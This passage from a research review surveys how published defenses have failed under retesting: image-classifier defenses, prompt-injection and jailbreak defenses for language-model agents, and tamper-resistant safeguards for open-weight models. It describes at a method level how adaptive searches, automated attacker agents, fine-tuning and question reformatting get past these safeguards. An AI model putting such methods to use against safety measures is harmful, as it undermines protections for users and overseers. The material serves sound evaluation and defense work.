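| k-Winners-Take-All, with adversarial training | 50.0% | 0.16% | No attack that queried the defended network |
| Error-correcting codes | 57% | Under 5% | Unstable arithmetic spoiled the gradient |
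| Ensemble diversity | 48.4% | 0% | Attacks stopped after 10 steps |
| Mixup inference | About 57% | 43.9% | Averaged finished attacks, not the gradient at each step |
| ME-Net, with adversarial training | About 50% | 32% | Ignored the defense's random choices |
| Asymmetrical adversarial training | 55% | 37% | The attack pursued the wrong goal |

Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defenses, but the outcomes were very different. Some defenses lost all their robustness. The network used with mixup inference already had an accuracy of 42.5% under attack without the defense, so the retest removed only the benefit that the defense had added. Tramèr and colleagues thought the work on asymmetrical adversarial training had been done correctly, and at first expected the defense to hold. They found one mistake, in the formula that defined the attack's goal, and correcting it lowered the defense's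 accuracy under attack by 18 points.

Retesters had to develop new techniques in 2018 but needed only well-known methods in 2020. Tramèr and colleagues concluded that developers had the technical means to test their defenses but lacked a sound way of doing so. The thirteen claims failed mostly because of attacks that the developers could have run before publication, not because attacks improved in later years.

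### Why no single attack would have been enough

Tramèr and colleagues advised against relying on a fixed list of past attacks to test new defenses, and their own attacks varied from one defense to the next. To break k-Winners-Take-All, they had to search beyond the picture's immediate surroundings. They got past the error-correcting codes by removing a final calculation that made the gradient unstable. Several detectors could be fooled by changing a picture so that its internal features matched those of an ordinary picture of something else. Ensemble diversity, which combines several networks trained to disagree, mostly needed an attack that ran for longer. The team sorted its methods into six broad themes, and the most common, attacking the whole defense at once, applied to seven of the thirteen defenses.

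They also proposed an informal principle that, for any given attack, someone can build a defense that stops it but is still not robust. For example, gradient masking stops any attack that needs the gradient. The principle also applies to a list of attacks, because running ten attacks and keeping the best result for each picture is itself one larger attack. A weak defense that passes every attack on a published list can therefore exist, however long the list becomes.

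Defenses that stop only the standard attacks tend to appear in practice because developers try many ideas and publish those that pass the usual tests. Some ideas pass because they are robust, and others because they happen to block the attacks used in those tests. Passing is weaker evidence of robustness when those attacks are better known.

Tramèr and colleagues also found that researchers often tested a new defense by running an unchanged attack that had broken an earlier one. The researchers could call this an adaptive evaluation even though they had not adapted the attack to the new defense. Running a fixed list of attacks can still show that a defense is weak, and it takes an afternoon instead of weeks of a specialist's time. If the defense passes, someone still needs to study how it works and look for its weakest part.

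### AutoAttack

Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, noted that some papers tried to follow the published guidelines and still got the evaluation wrong. They blamed the many settings that testers had to adjust for each defense. Their program, AutoAttack, runs a strong set of four attacks with fixed settings and counts a picture as misclassified if any attack succeeds. Two are improved versions of PGD, one looks for the smallest change that alters the label, and one searches at random without using the gradient.

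Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers at recent conferences. All but one were weaker than reported. The exception differed from its published figure by 0.03 points, and its developers had run PGD with 180 restarts for each picture. The drops in accuracy under attack varied widely. Among the 49 classifiers that made no random choices, about half lost less than five points. Thirteen lost more than ten, and one, tested on handwritten digits, fell from 64.25% to zero. Croce and Hein could test only classifiers whose developers supplied the model or the code. Several developers never answered, and the classifiers left out may well have been weaker.

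The four attacks often gave different results. Against one classifier, one improved version of PGD left accuracy at 89.48%, while the other reduced it to zero. The two versions differ mainly in their formula for measuring the classifier's error. A tester who used only the first version would have reported an excellent defense.

Croce and Hein also tested a version of k-Winners-Take-All with a reported accuracy of 52.4%. The attack that looks for the smallest change had no effect. Random search reduced accuracy to 20.44%, and AutoAttack's four attacks together reduced it to 18.50%. This showed that most of the reported robustness was false, but the attack that Tramèr and colleagues designed by hand had reduced accuracy to almost zero. The two teams may not have tested the same trained network. The two studies had four defenses in common, and on two of them AutoAttack succeeded only partly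 while the hand-designed attacks succeeded completely. AutoAttack also cannot test many of the detectors directly. Croce and Hein recommended it as the minimum test for a new defense.

Croce and colleagues argue that the public ranking can use fixed attacks to measure robustness accurately in most cases if it restricts which defenses it accepts. It excludes defenses whose gradients are generally zero, defenses that make random choices, and defenses that run their own search while processing a picture. These restrictions rule out the main known ways of hiding the gradient, but they also rule out any sound defense that works in one of those ways. In case somebody finds a new way to hide the gradient, the organizers accept adaptive attacks from outsiders and list the lowest accuracy anyone has established for each defense.

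### What adversarial training kept

Adversarial training lost little in any of the retests. In the version that Mądry and colleagues published in 2018, the developer looks for the weights θ that minimize the average, over the training pictures, of

max loss(x + δ, y; θ), taken over all δ with |δ| ≤ ε.

The loss measures how wrong the classifier is. For each picture, PGD finds the change that raises the loss most, and training then adjusts the weights to lower the loss. The method repeats these two steps thousands of times before anyone publishes the classifier. It adds no rounding step or random choice that could mask the gradient.

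Athalye and colleagues measured the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' classifier under attack at 47% and could not refute the claims made for it. Croce and Hein's AutoAttack reduced the figure on CIFAR-10 from 47.04% to 44.04%, and on handwritten digits from 89.62% to 88.50%. It helps that they are a separate team, because Carlini co-wrote three of the four retests and Mądry co-wrote one. The other defense from ICLR 2018 that held up did so partly because its developers claimed so little for it. They had already run a strong attack and reported 16% accuracy at half the usual limit on perturbation size, where Mądry and colleagues' classifier kept more than 70%.

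Adversarial training gives real but narrow protection. The classifier that Mądry and colleagues trained labels 87% of ordinary pictures correctly, but fewer than half of attacked ones. It learns to resist the kind of change used in training, and Athalye and colleagues note that it gains only limited robustness when the attacker measures the size of a change differently. Adversarial training can also make a classifier worse at handling some distortions that involve no attacker. On pictures with heavy artificial fog, Croce and colleagues found that three adversarially trained classifiers labeled between 22% and 39% correctly, compared with 74% for an undefended one. On average across many kinds of distortion, though, adversarial training helps.

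### Robust accuracy since 2020

Later work has mostly refined adversarial training by using larger networks and more training pictures, some of them made by image generators. In the *RobustBench* table as of May 2026, the best classifier from 2019 has a robust accuracy of 59.53% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255. The best from 2020 has 65.87%, the best from 2023 has 71.07%, and the leader, from a 2024 paper, has 73.71%. The leader labels 93.68% of ordinary pictures correctly, so an attacker can still make it fail on about a fifth of the pictures it would otherwise get right. No entry comes from a 2025 or 2026 paper. Progress may have slowed, or researchers may have stopped submitting. The table also omits a few classifiers from the full ranking that people can't download.

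The older entries may be more informative. Eight of the classifiers that Croce and Hein tested in 2020 are still in the table, with the same robust accuracy to the second decimal place. Their weights have not changed, and anyone could submit a better attack, which would have lowered the listed figure if accepted. Perhaps few people have tried, since lowering an old classifier's accuracy by another point earns little recognition. Still, a fixed defense can apparently keep most of its measured strength for years once a strong and varied set of attacks has tested it. The eight figures lie between 41% and 60%, well below what many of the broken defenses had claimed.

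## Twelve language-model defenses retested in 2025

Carlini and Tramèr, who had worked on the image retests, later joined a team of fourteen that retested defenses for language models. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) reports attacks on twelve published defenses, with methods adjusted to each, and none withstood them. Against most of the defenses, the attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time, although most of the developers had reported success rates near zero. The attacks change the text a model reads, not its weights, so people can use them against both hosted and released models.

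### Two threats and four kinds of defense

In a jailbreak, the user tries to get help that the developer wants the model to refuse. In a prompt injection, the user is honest, but a third party hides instructions in an email or web page that the model reads for them. Injections are most dangerous for agents, which are models connected to tools such as an email account, because an agent that follows the hidden instructions can take harmful actions, such as sending or deleting emails.

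The difference between jailbreaks and prompt injections matters for released weights because the person running the model is the attacker in one case and the possible victim in the other. Someone who downloads a model to misuse it will switch off any defense that is not stored in the weights. But an injection threatens people who run the model for ordinary work, such as an office assistant, and they have good reason to install a better defense when one appears. Nasr and colleagues tested ten of the defenses against injections and only two, RPO and Circuit Breakers, against jailbreaks. Of those two, only Circuit Breakers is stored in the weights.

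The twelve defenses were chosen to cover a wide range of techniques. Three of them add text to the prompt. Spotlighting marks which parts to trust, Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted material, and RPO adds a passage automatically optimized to prevent harmful answers. Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model further on examples of attacks. Protect AI, PromptGuard, PIGuard and Model Armor are filters, separate programs that try to recognize and block attacks.

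Data Sentinel and MELON depend on a secret. Data Sentinel gives the incoming text to a second model and asks it to ignore the text and repeat a hidden key. If the model doesn't repeat the key, it has probably followed instructions in the text instead. MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request replaced by a harmless one. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from the incoming text, so MELON flags an injection.

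The attackers had one of three levels of access. With full access, they could see the weights and calculate gradients, as anyone can with a released model. At the middle level, they could send requests and see the probabilities the model gave to possible outputs. At the lowest level, which is typical for hosted models, they could see only the finished output.

The team drew on four existing types of attack: following gradients, training an attacker model by trial and error, running an automated search that keeps varying its most promising attempts, and asking people to try to break the defense. For each defense, they picked what they thought most likely to work.

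### What the retests measured

For seven of the defenses, the clearest comparison comes from AgentDojo, a set of simulated workplaces in which an agent handles tasks such as email, travel bookings and chat. The researchers used 80 combinations of a user's task and an attacker's goal. The fixed attack in the table is a single template supplied with AgentDojo. The search could make up to 800 attempts at each combination, and the attack counted as successful if any attempt worked. The last column gives the share of ordinary tasks that the agent completed with the defense in place.

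| Defense | Family | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search, GPT-5 Mini | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30% | 100% | 75% | 74% |
| Spotlighting | Prompting | 28% | 99% | 47% | 75% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Prompting | 21% | 95% | 69% | 73% |
| Protect AI | Filter | 15% | 90% | 81% | 39% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 26% | 94% | 75% | 72% |
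| PIGuard | Filter | 0% | 71% | 49% | 39% |
| Model Armor | Filter | 28% | 90% | 56% | 59% |
| MELON | Secret | 0% | 89% | 71% | 58% |

The fixed attack never succeeded against GPT-5 Mini, with or without a defense. A developer who tested only on that model could have reported a 0% attack success rate for a defense that did nothing. The fixed attack sometimes worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, and PromptGuard and Model Armor barely reduced its success rate there.

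PIGuard withstood the search best on Gemini, but the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks with it. Nasr and colleagues conclude that the prompting defenses add no robustness. Their figures for GPT-5 Mini support this less clearly, since Spotlighting lowered the search's success rate from 75% to 47%. They believe a larger budget would raise the rates on that model, but they didn't try one. The Protect AI figures leave out goals that the filter made impossible by blanking out the data the attacker wanted, so they probably understate the filter's strength.

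The other five defenses did no better. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported that AgentDojo's fixed attacks succeeded 2% of the time, but the search succeeded 96% of the time. On HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests, a trained attacker model succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers and 98% against RPO. It also succeeded every time against StruQ. Data Sentinel's developers had reported that it missed almost no attacks. In the retest, the attacker evaded it every time and made the model do a different task from the one assigned with over 80% accuracy, about the same as with no defense.

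Keeping MELON secret from the attacker gave only a little extra protection. On the open-weight model Llama 3.3 70B, the search succeeded 76% of the time without information about the defense and 95% when the researchers gave it full details of MELON's paper and code.

### The competition

Nasr and colleagues also ran a public competition with 40 challenges, more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent work and revise their attempts, but did not know whether a defense was in place. The team compared the search with the participants on 29 combinations of task, model and defense. The search succeeded 69% of the time, while for each combination at least one participant succeeded.

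That comparison is between hundreds of people and a single run of a program. Only three participants attempted all 29 combinations. The best succeeded on 75% of them, and the search outperformed the other two participants. Most submissions failed. In the Protect AI challenge, the success rate against GPT-5 rounded to 0.0%, with or without the filter. Nasr and colleagues say that competitors beat every challenge, so any success there must have been extremely rare.

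The competition's success rates don't measure how much any defense helped, because participants chose what to submit and how often. Submissions against Gemini 2.5 Flash succeeded 23.8% of the time with PromptGuard in place and 9.3% without it. The filter probably didn't help the attackers, and the two groups of submissions probably differed in skill and effort.

### Why training on old attacks did not carry over

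Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign were meant to teach a model what attacks have in common by training it on many examples. But the examples came from a limited set of templates and optimization programs, and a model can learn to reject those by features that a new attack doesn't need. A model that handles only familiar cases is still partly useful in ordinary uses of machine learning, but an attacker will look for unfamiliar ones.

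Adversarial training worked better on images because the developer recomputed the attack against the current weights at every step. Nasr and colleagues say that only this kind of training has produced meaningful robustness, and only against the kind of attack used in it. It is hard to reproduce for language models, partly because nobody has defined everything an attacker might write, whereas image researchers can define the allowed changes with a simple rule, such as a limit on each pixel. Attacks on language models also take more computation. One standard gradient method takes 500 steps with 512 queries each, or 256,000 queries, to find a string of 20 tokens (words or pieces of words). Repeating that throughout training would require a very large amount of computation.

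The expense also helps explain why developers, according to Nasr and colleagues, reuse fixed lists of old attacks or run a general attack program unchanged and on a small budget. The paper goes too far in calling this "strictly worse" than the situation in image research a decade earlier.

 

Adaptive attacks became the norm in papers on image defenses only by 2020, and Data Sentinel's developers had at least tried some of their own. Unlike image researchers, testers of language models have no program that finds attacks with little compute and more reliably than any person.

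### How far the result reaches

Nasr and colleagues chose the twelve defenses for variety, as in the 2020 image retest, so the failure of all twelve does not give a general failure rate. They also deliberately left out plan-then-execute designs, such as CaMeL, which decide what actions an agent will take before it reads any untrusted text. The attack was bound to fail against these designs in most of their scenarios, and they add that such designs suit only a limited set of tasks. The omission is fair in a study of attacks, but it excluded the defenses most likely to withstand attack.

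The rates also can't be used to rank the defenses, because the team mostly followed each defense's original test. The 100% for Circuit Breakers is on harmful requests, and the 71% for PIGuard is on office tasks.

Nasr and colleagues put no limit on computing power because they wanted to know whether a defense could be broken, not how hard it was to break. In their view, a defense that a cluster of graphics processors can break in a day isn't secure. The search needed much less computing power than that, with successful attacks taking a median of 13 to 110 queries, depending on the model and defense. Against filters, though, the search also received the filter's confidence score, which an outsider would not normally see.

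The main results cover single defenses, but real systems often combine several. The team partly tested combinations by also running the outer defenses around MetaSecAlign, a version of Llama 3.3 70B with extra training. Adding the PIGuard filter lowered the search's success rate against MetaSecAlign from 96% to 64%. With PIGuard around the ordinary Llama model, the rate was 61%, so the extra training added no measurable protection behind the filter. A hosted service can have further layers that the study did not test, such as account bans and classifiers that the provider keeps updating.

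Two of PIGuard's four developers co-wrote the closest thing to a reply, *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026). Ma, Li and colleagues accept that fixed tests overstate robustness, but object that the attacks in the 2025 study often involved a person, which makes them hard to reproduce or scale up. Their new automated test raised the attack success rate against PIGuard from 0.0% to 28.0% on GPT-4o-mini.

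Three of PIGuard's developers also worked on *AgentDyn* (2026), which concludes instead that attacks currently lag behind defenses. In its tests, hand-designed adaptive attacks succeeded only 2.1% to 5.6% of the time against GPT-5-mini, GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 2025 study used different tasks, but its search succeeded against an undefended GPT-5 Mini in 75% of cases, so the low rates in *AgentDyn* may be due more to weak attacks than to robust models.

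### The falling cost of adapting an attack

Adapting an attack to a defense used to require a specialist. *AutoAdvExBench* (Carlini, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how much of that work an AI agent could do alone. It used 51 implementations of image defenses from published research code and 24 tidier versions from a self-study course. The agent received a defense's code and had to write a program that altered 1,000 images within the usual limits. The agent succeeded if the classifier's accuracy fell below half its normal level.

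The first version of *AutoAdvExBench*, from March 2025, reports that the best agent broke 21% of the research defenses and another agent broke 75% of the course exercises. Attacks cost between $0.51 and $3.74 per defense. In the conference version, a group of agents combined broke 37% of the research defenses and 87% of the course exercises. Among single models, Claude Opus 4 broke 30% of the research defenses, compared with 13% for the older Claude Sonnet 3.5.

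Many of the failures were programming problems. The best agent in the first version got only 31 of the 51 research defenses to run in the form it needed, and no agent broke any of the 16 that used an outdated version of the TensorFlow library. Agents with better programming skills would overcome that obstacle without any advance in attack methods. Carlini and colleagues caution that they may have run some defenses with poor settings, so a success in their test doesn't prove that the original defense is broken.

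AutoDojo automates attacks on language-model agents. An AI model writes an injection, receives only its success rate, and revises it over six rounds. Ma and colleagues tested this on ten defenses and five models. On GPT-4o-mini, the success rate against a filter called DataFilter rose from 12.6% to 33.4%. Success also depended heavily on how precise the user's request was. PIGuard let through 17.3% of attacks when the user spelled out the task, and 54.2% when the user told the agent to do whatever a document said.

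Some defenses did hold. CaMeL, which the 2025 study had skipped, was the most effective overall, though it also caused the largest loss of ordinary usefulness on four of the five models. ROPE, which four members of the AutoDojo team helped build, also kept attack success low and reduced usefulness by at most 7 points. Both designs restrict what the agent may do with untrusted text, however it is worded, so they don't have to recognize an attack. The restriction is in the program around the model, so it protects only users who want it.

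Automated attackers have limits. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) found that an automated search succeeded in 45.2% of attempts against a small open-weight model but only about 5% against GPT-5. Attacks tuned on small open models did not transfer to GPT-5. *APEX* (2026), a paper on protecting agents, left AutoDojo out of its stress tests because it added little to the fixed attacks on DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

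An attacker's skill may transfer better than finished attacks do. *AutoPI* (2026) compares several automated attackers with equal computing budgets against the model Qwen3.6-35B. An attacker with no prior training succeeded in 68.2% of cases. Another, trained on a related test and against other models, succeeded in 84.1% of cases, including 42.6% on its first attempt. *Claudini* (2026) reports that AI agents with access to more than 30 existing attack methods devised stronger ones, mostly by recombining the existing methods.

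Fixed attacks lose their value as tests. In *SIR* (2026), a study of agents that operate computers, a hand-written attack succeeded 16% of the time against Claude Opus 4.6, 4% against Opus 4.8 and never against Gemini 3.5 Flash. An attacker that learned from earlier attempts still succeeded at a substantial rate against all three.

Newer hosted models resist some adaptive attacks much better. According to Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026), attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Claude Opus 5 and 20.0% against GPT-5.6 Sol. These rates apply only to the stated number of attempts. For an older model, The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports success rates of 4.7% after one attempt, 33.6% after ten and 63% after a hundred. If every attempt had the same independent 4.7% chance,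 attackers would have succeeded within a hundred attempts about 99% of the time. Some targets were evidently much harder than others, and a tester can't tell from a few attempts how many will withstand a long attack.

Developers can use the same automated attackers before a release, which should bring their tests closer to the best attacks available at the time. After the release, people attacking the model can use later versions of these tools. Hofer and colleagues found that more capable AI models wrote more effective injections, as long as their safety training didn't make them refuse. A safeguard in published weights may therefore face stronger attacks each year even without new methods, because the same search program improves whenever somebody runs it with a newer model.

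## Tamper-resistant training for open-weight models, 2024 to 2026

Anyone who has a model's weights can train away its refusals, often in a few fine-tuning steps, each a small update to the weights based on a batch of examples. Researchers have therefore tried to build tamper-resistant safeguards, meaning safeguards that survive further training by others. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa, Bharathi et al., 2024) introduced one of the best-known methods, Tampering Attack Resistance (TAR), which several other teams have since tested.

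### How TAR works

In TAR's threat model, the attacker has full access to the weights but limited compute, for example 500 steps of fine-tuning. Tamirisa and colleagues assume that no attacker will spend a large share of the original training cost, since anyone with that much money could train a model without safeguards. They exclude prompt-based attacks.

The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, which doesn't have to resist tampering. For knowledge about weapons, the developer trains the model so that hazardous text produces random-looking activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next.

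The second stage makes the safeguard resistant to tampering. The developer picks an attack from a prepared set and fine-tunes a temporary copy of the current model for 64 steps, as an attacker would. The developer then measures how well the safeguard survived in the copy and adjusts the original weights to help it survive the next attack. A separate part of the loss keeps the model's behavior on ordinary text close to what it was. For weapons knowledge, TAR repeats this cycle 750 times.

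The method has the general form

loss = L_align(θ) + λR(θ′), with θ′ = SimAttack(θ).

Here θ stands for the weights the developer will release and θ′ for the weights after the simulated attack. L_align is low when the released model is safe and useful, R is high when the attacked copy has lost its safeguard, and λ sets the balance between them.

Calculating exactly how θ affects θ′ would mean tracing the effect through all 64 steps, which takes a lot of computation. TAR instead treats the change made by the attack, d = θ′ − θ, as a constant. Moving θ then moves θ′ by the same amount, so the developer can calculate the gradient of R at θ′ and apply it to θ. This is an approximation, because an attack that starts from different weights would make a different change.

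The choice of the objective R made a large difference. In 2023, Henderson and colleagues had proposed "self-destructing models", trained with a method called MLAC that aims to hinder harmful fine-tuning by keeping the attacker's loss high. When Tamirisa and colleagues tried this kind of objective on a larger model, the attacker's loss rose sharply for the first few steps and then fell again. They got better results by rewarding the attacked copy for being as uncertain as possible about the next word, which eventually held back the simulated attack over its whole length.

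### The attacker in the formula

The developer writes the SimAttack program before release, choosing its data, its method of updating the weights, and its number of steps. Training lowers R for the attacks this program can produce. The safeguard may also withstand other attacks, but the formula doesn't cover them, so the developer can only find out by testing. The released weights continue to reflect what the developer assumed about attackers during training, even after attackers change their methods.

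Adversarial training for image classifiers also trains against a simulated attack. It worked better, partly because the simulated attack searched the same small region of changes that the claim covered. A person who fine-tunes a model can move the weights any distance in any direction. TAR's threat model limits the attacker's computing budget rather than how far the weights can move. Its training simulates 64 steps, but its developers claim resistance to hundreds, so the claim depended from the start on the defense generalizing to longer attacks.

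### The original evaluation

Tamirisa and colleagues measured weapons knowledge with WMDP, a set of 3,668 multiple-choice questions on expert knowledge related to biological, chemical and cyber weapons. Random guessing scores 25%. They applied TAR to Llama-3-8B-Instruct and ran up to 26 fine-tuning attacks for each subject. The table shows the percentage of correct answers. Figures marked "after attacks" are averages over the attacks. The last column covers general knowledge outside the restricted subject.

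| Subject | No defense | TAR, before attacks | Best rival method, after attacks | TAR, after attacks | General knowledge, without and with TAR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biosecurity | 70.5 | 28.1 | 61.3 | 35.2 | 67.3 / 54.7 |
| Chemical security | 47.8 | 28.4 | 44.3 | 27.1 | 68.2 / 56.5 |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4 | 23.6 | 41.3 | 28.6 | 68.2 / 60.7 |

On these averages, TAR performed far better than the other methods, but it lowered general knowledge scores by about 11 points. It was much less effective at preserving refusals. After five fine-tuning attacks, harmful requests succeeded 63.9% of the time on average against the TAR model, compared with 72.5% for a model with ordinary refusal training.

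TAR's developers had tested their defense more seriously than many of the image researchers of 2018. Their 26 attacks included some that had broken earlier versions of TAR. They also reported that the method held up unevenly against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, which trains a small add-on instead of all the weights, and against some learning rates, which set the size of each training step. They thought future work could easily fix these weaknesses and showed that targeted patches were possible, though a patch could protect only later releases.

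### Running the same attacks again

Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025) retested the public TAR models and a similar defense, RepNoise, in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They quote an earlier version of the TAR paper that made the stronger claim of resisting as many as 5,000 fine-tuning steps. RepNoise pushes a model's activations on harmful questions and answers toward random noise. Rosati and colleagues, who developed it, had reported that the model still refused more than 90% of harmful test questions after fine-tuning on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

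Qi and colleagues first retested RepNoise with almost no changes to the original test. They shuffled the training examples, which the original code had fed in the same order every time, and ran each attack five times. At two of the three learning rates, the worst of the five runs left the defended model almost as harmful as the same model without RepNoise.

They also repeated three of the original attacks on TAR, five times each. TAR's developers had reported that two of these failed completely and that the third raised accuracy on the biosecurity questions to about 45%. In the reruns, the best result for each attack was above 60%, close to the accuracy of the undefended model. The developers' figures lay within the range of the reruns, so they had measured correctly, but an attacker can run an attack five times and keep the best result.

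Other small changes had similar effects. When Qi and colleagues replaced the developers' training software with a widely used alternative, attacks on both RepNoise and TAR became more reliable, and a model with RepNoise was no better protected than an undefended one. Changing how the learning rate varied during training made a previously unreliable attack on TAR work consistently.

In the runs that TAR had resisted, the gradients in the first few steps were enormous. Qi and colleagues suspect that these attacks failed because the resulting jumps in the weights damaged the model. Once the early steps were stable, the attack went smoothly. The early instability closely resembles the spike that TAR's developers had seen with the older objective and tried to design away.

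Perhaps the most damaging result came from changing the fine-tuning data. Training on 100 harmless examples largely restored the RepNoise model's harmful answers, and the TAR model's weapons knowledge largely returned after fine-tuning on the same data its developers had used to preserve ordinary knowledge. Both defenses were supposed to remove harmful information, but it had evidently stayed in the weights, since training on unrelated material should not bring back information that has been removed. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes the same problem with unlearning methods more generally, some of which failed after fine-tuning on as few as ten unrelated examples.

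Attackers could bypass the safeguard in the first public version of the TAR model without fine-tuning it. When Qi and colleagues put the biosecurity questions in a different format, the model answered more than 45% correctly. A second version fixed this, but harmless biology questions also triggered its safeguard.

Qi and colleagues also objected to the use of averages. Of the 28 attacks in the version they examined, 20 used the same data and the same basic approach with different settings. Only two used the parameter-efficient method that largely broke TAR. Suppose 26 attacks leave accuracy at 27% and two raise it to 65%. The average of 29.7% would make the defense look successful, even though an attacker would use one of the two attacks that work.

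None of this required new attack methods. Qi and colleagues mostly stayed within the threat models the two sets of developers had stated, and varied details that any attacker would vary, sometimes without meaning to.

### Fifteen defenses, four templates

The two defenses may have failed only because each was badly designed. In May 2026, Zloczower and colleagues looked for a weakness shared by fifteen defenses, twelve of which had appeared since 2025. They first sorted the fifteen by aim. Twelve are "anchoring" defenses, which try to stop the model from learning harmful behavior. The other three are self-destruction defenses, which let the attacker proceed but try to make the model useless in the process.

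They then reduce the training objectives to four templates. In the table, L_h is the model's loss on harmful answers, which a defender wants to keep high.

| Template | Main term in the loss | What it protects | Defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust region | max L_align(θ + δ), over a limited set of changes δ | The model near its released state | Vaccine, T-Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, LoX, AntiDote |
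| Information removal | −βL_h(θ) + αR_purge(θ) | The activations that existed during training | RepNoise, part of KT-IPA |
| Look-ahead | λR(θ′) | The result of a short simulated attack | MLAC, TAR, Booster, Antibody, CTRAP, part of KT-IPA |
| Coupling | L_couple(θ) | A trained link between harmful and ordinary behavior | SEAM, SDD |

The boundaries between the templates are loose. The paper's table puts AntiDote in the first template, while its text describes AntiDote under the third. But the sorting makes the limits of each kind of protection easier to see.

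SEAM, a self-destruction defense, is a good example. Let g_h be the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and g_b the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks. An attacker's small step changes the weights by −ηg_h, where η is the learning rate, and the ordinary loss then changes by about

−η(g_h · g_b).

SEAM trains a model so that its gradients on harmful data (g_h) and ordinary data (g_b) point in opposing directions. Because g_h · g_b is then negative, a fine-tuning step that lowers the loss on harmful data raises the loss on ordinary data, and the attacker's model gets worse at everything else. This holds for a small step from the released weights. After many steps, both gradients have changed, and SEAM's training is no longer running to keep them opposed.

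SDD trains the model on examples that answer harmful questions with fluent but unrelated text. Undoing this training is meant to damage the model's ability to follow instructions. CTRAP simulates one step of harmful fine-tuning and trains the resulting model to repeat a fixed error token in ordinary conversation.

### What happened when training continued

Zloczower and colleagues predicted that this kind of protection would wear off as the attacker kept training. They applied six of the defenses (Vaccine, VAA, SAM-unlearning, Booster, CTRAP and SDD) to four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (Llama-2, Llama-3.1, Qwen3 and Zephyr). They then fine-tuned each defended model on 9,000 harmful examples, with three passes through the set at each of three learning rates, for a total of 72 runs. They measured each run at 21 points and ran the same attack on the undefended models for comparison.

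An automated judge called StrongREJECT scored the answers to 1,000 other harmful questions from 0 to 1, based on how useful they were for the request. In all 72 runs, the model scored as more harmful at the end than at release, with a mean rise of 0.372.

The "all 72" result is weaker than it sounds, because it counts any rise in harmfulness and the smallest was 0.022. Comparing defended models with undefended ones is more informative. On Llama-3.1 at the highest learning rate, the defenses made practically no difference: the six defended models ended between 0.515 and 0.527, and the undefended model ended at 0.528. Successful attacks also did not always reduce a model's general ability. At the same learning rate, Llama-2 with Vaccine went from 0.013 to 0.393 on harmfulness, while its accuracy on 600 general questions rose from 0.451 to 0.537.

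One defense, VAA, held on one model, Zephyr, keeping it at or below 0.069 at every measurement and learning rate. VAA simulates changes to the weights during training and emphasizes the safety examples on which the model does worst. Even before any attack, the protected Zephyr was much weaker than the original, with an accuracy of 0.425 compared with 0.664. Because the attack was limited to three passes through the data, Zloczower and colleagues don't claim that VAA would survive a longer one.

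In some other runs, capability fell as harmfulness rose, a partial success for the defender. Qwen3 with VAA peaked at 0.363 on harmfulness and ended at 0.241, but its accuracy dropped from 0.455 to 0.255, about chance level for four-choice questions. VAA is an anchoring defense and was not designed to make capability fall in this way. CTRAP was designed for that purpose, but Zephyr with CTRAP lost only about 7 points of accuracy while its harmfulness rose from 0.028 to 0.521.

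The study's limits mostly concern how far it generalizes. Each run used a single random seed, and all used the same harmful data. The team had also used the capability questions to choose settings for four of the defenses. The study did not test TAR, SEAM or any information-removal defense. SAM-unlearning had been designed to remove biology knowledge, so its result here is for an adapted version. On the other hand, the team deliberately used a simple attack that was not tailored to any of the defenses, whereas a serious attacker would tailor theirs.

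### Searching for the strongest attack

*TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) varied the type of attack instead of its length, testing nine kinds of tampering against 21 models, including TAR and four other defended versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. For each model and attack, it searched through 40 settings and kept the most harmful result that lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by no more than a tenth. Without that limit, the search produced a version of Qwen3-8B that scored as highly harmful but was probably not much use to anyone, because its accuracy had fallen from 59% to 18%.

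Every model, defended or not, ended above 0.74 on StrongREJECT under its worst attack. TAR had the best result of the defended versions, with a worst score 0.12 below the undefended model's 0.88. It paid heavily for this. Even before any attack, the TAR model's accuracy on the general knowledge test was about 0.18, compared with 0.45 for the original. (Hossain and colleagues attribute 8 points of the drop to answers in the wrong format.)

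They also rebuilt seven defenses, using the original papers' settings, and applied each to three models. TAR lowered the average score under malicious attacks from 0.85 to 0.79 on one model and had no effect on the other two. Four others left the score within 0.04 of the undefended score on both chat models tested. The last two, CTRL and T-Vaccine, ruined the Llama models' general knowledge, and the models still gave harmful answers after the attacks.

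These were all defenses that try to make a model refuse, so the results don't cover filtering of the training data.

### Attacks that involve no fine-tuning

A look-ahead defense prepares a model for an attacker who trains it. In May 2026, Kuo and colleagues reported attacks without training that succeeded 16% to 96% of the time. Their tests included TAR and SEAM, which fared quite differently. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama-3.1, the more effective of the two attack types succeeded against SEAM 73% to 96% of the time, depending on the set of harmful requests. It succeeded only slightly more often against an undefended model, at 85% to 97%.

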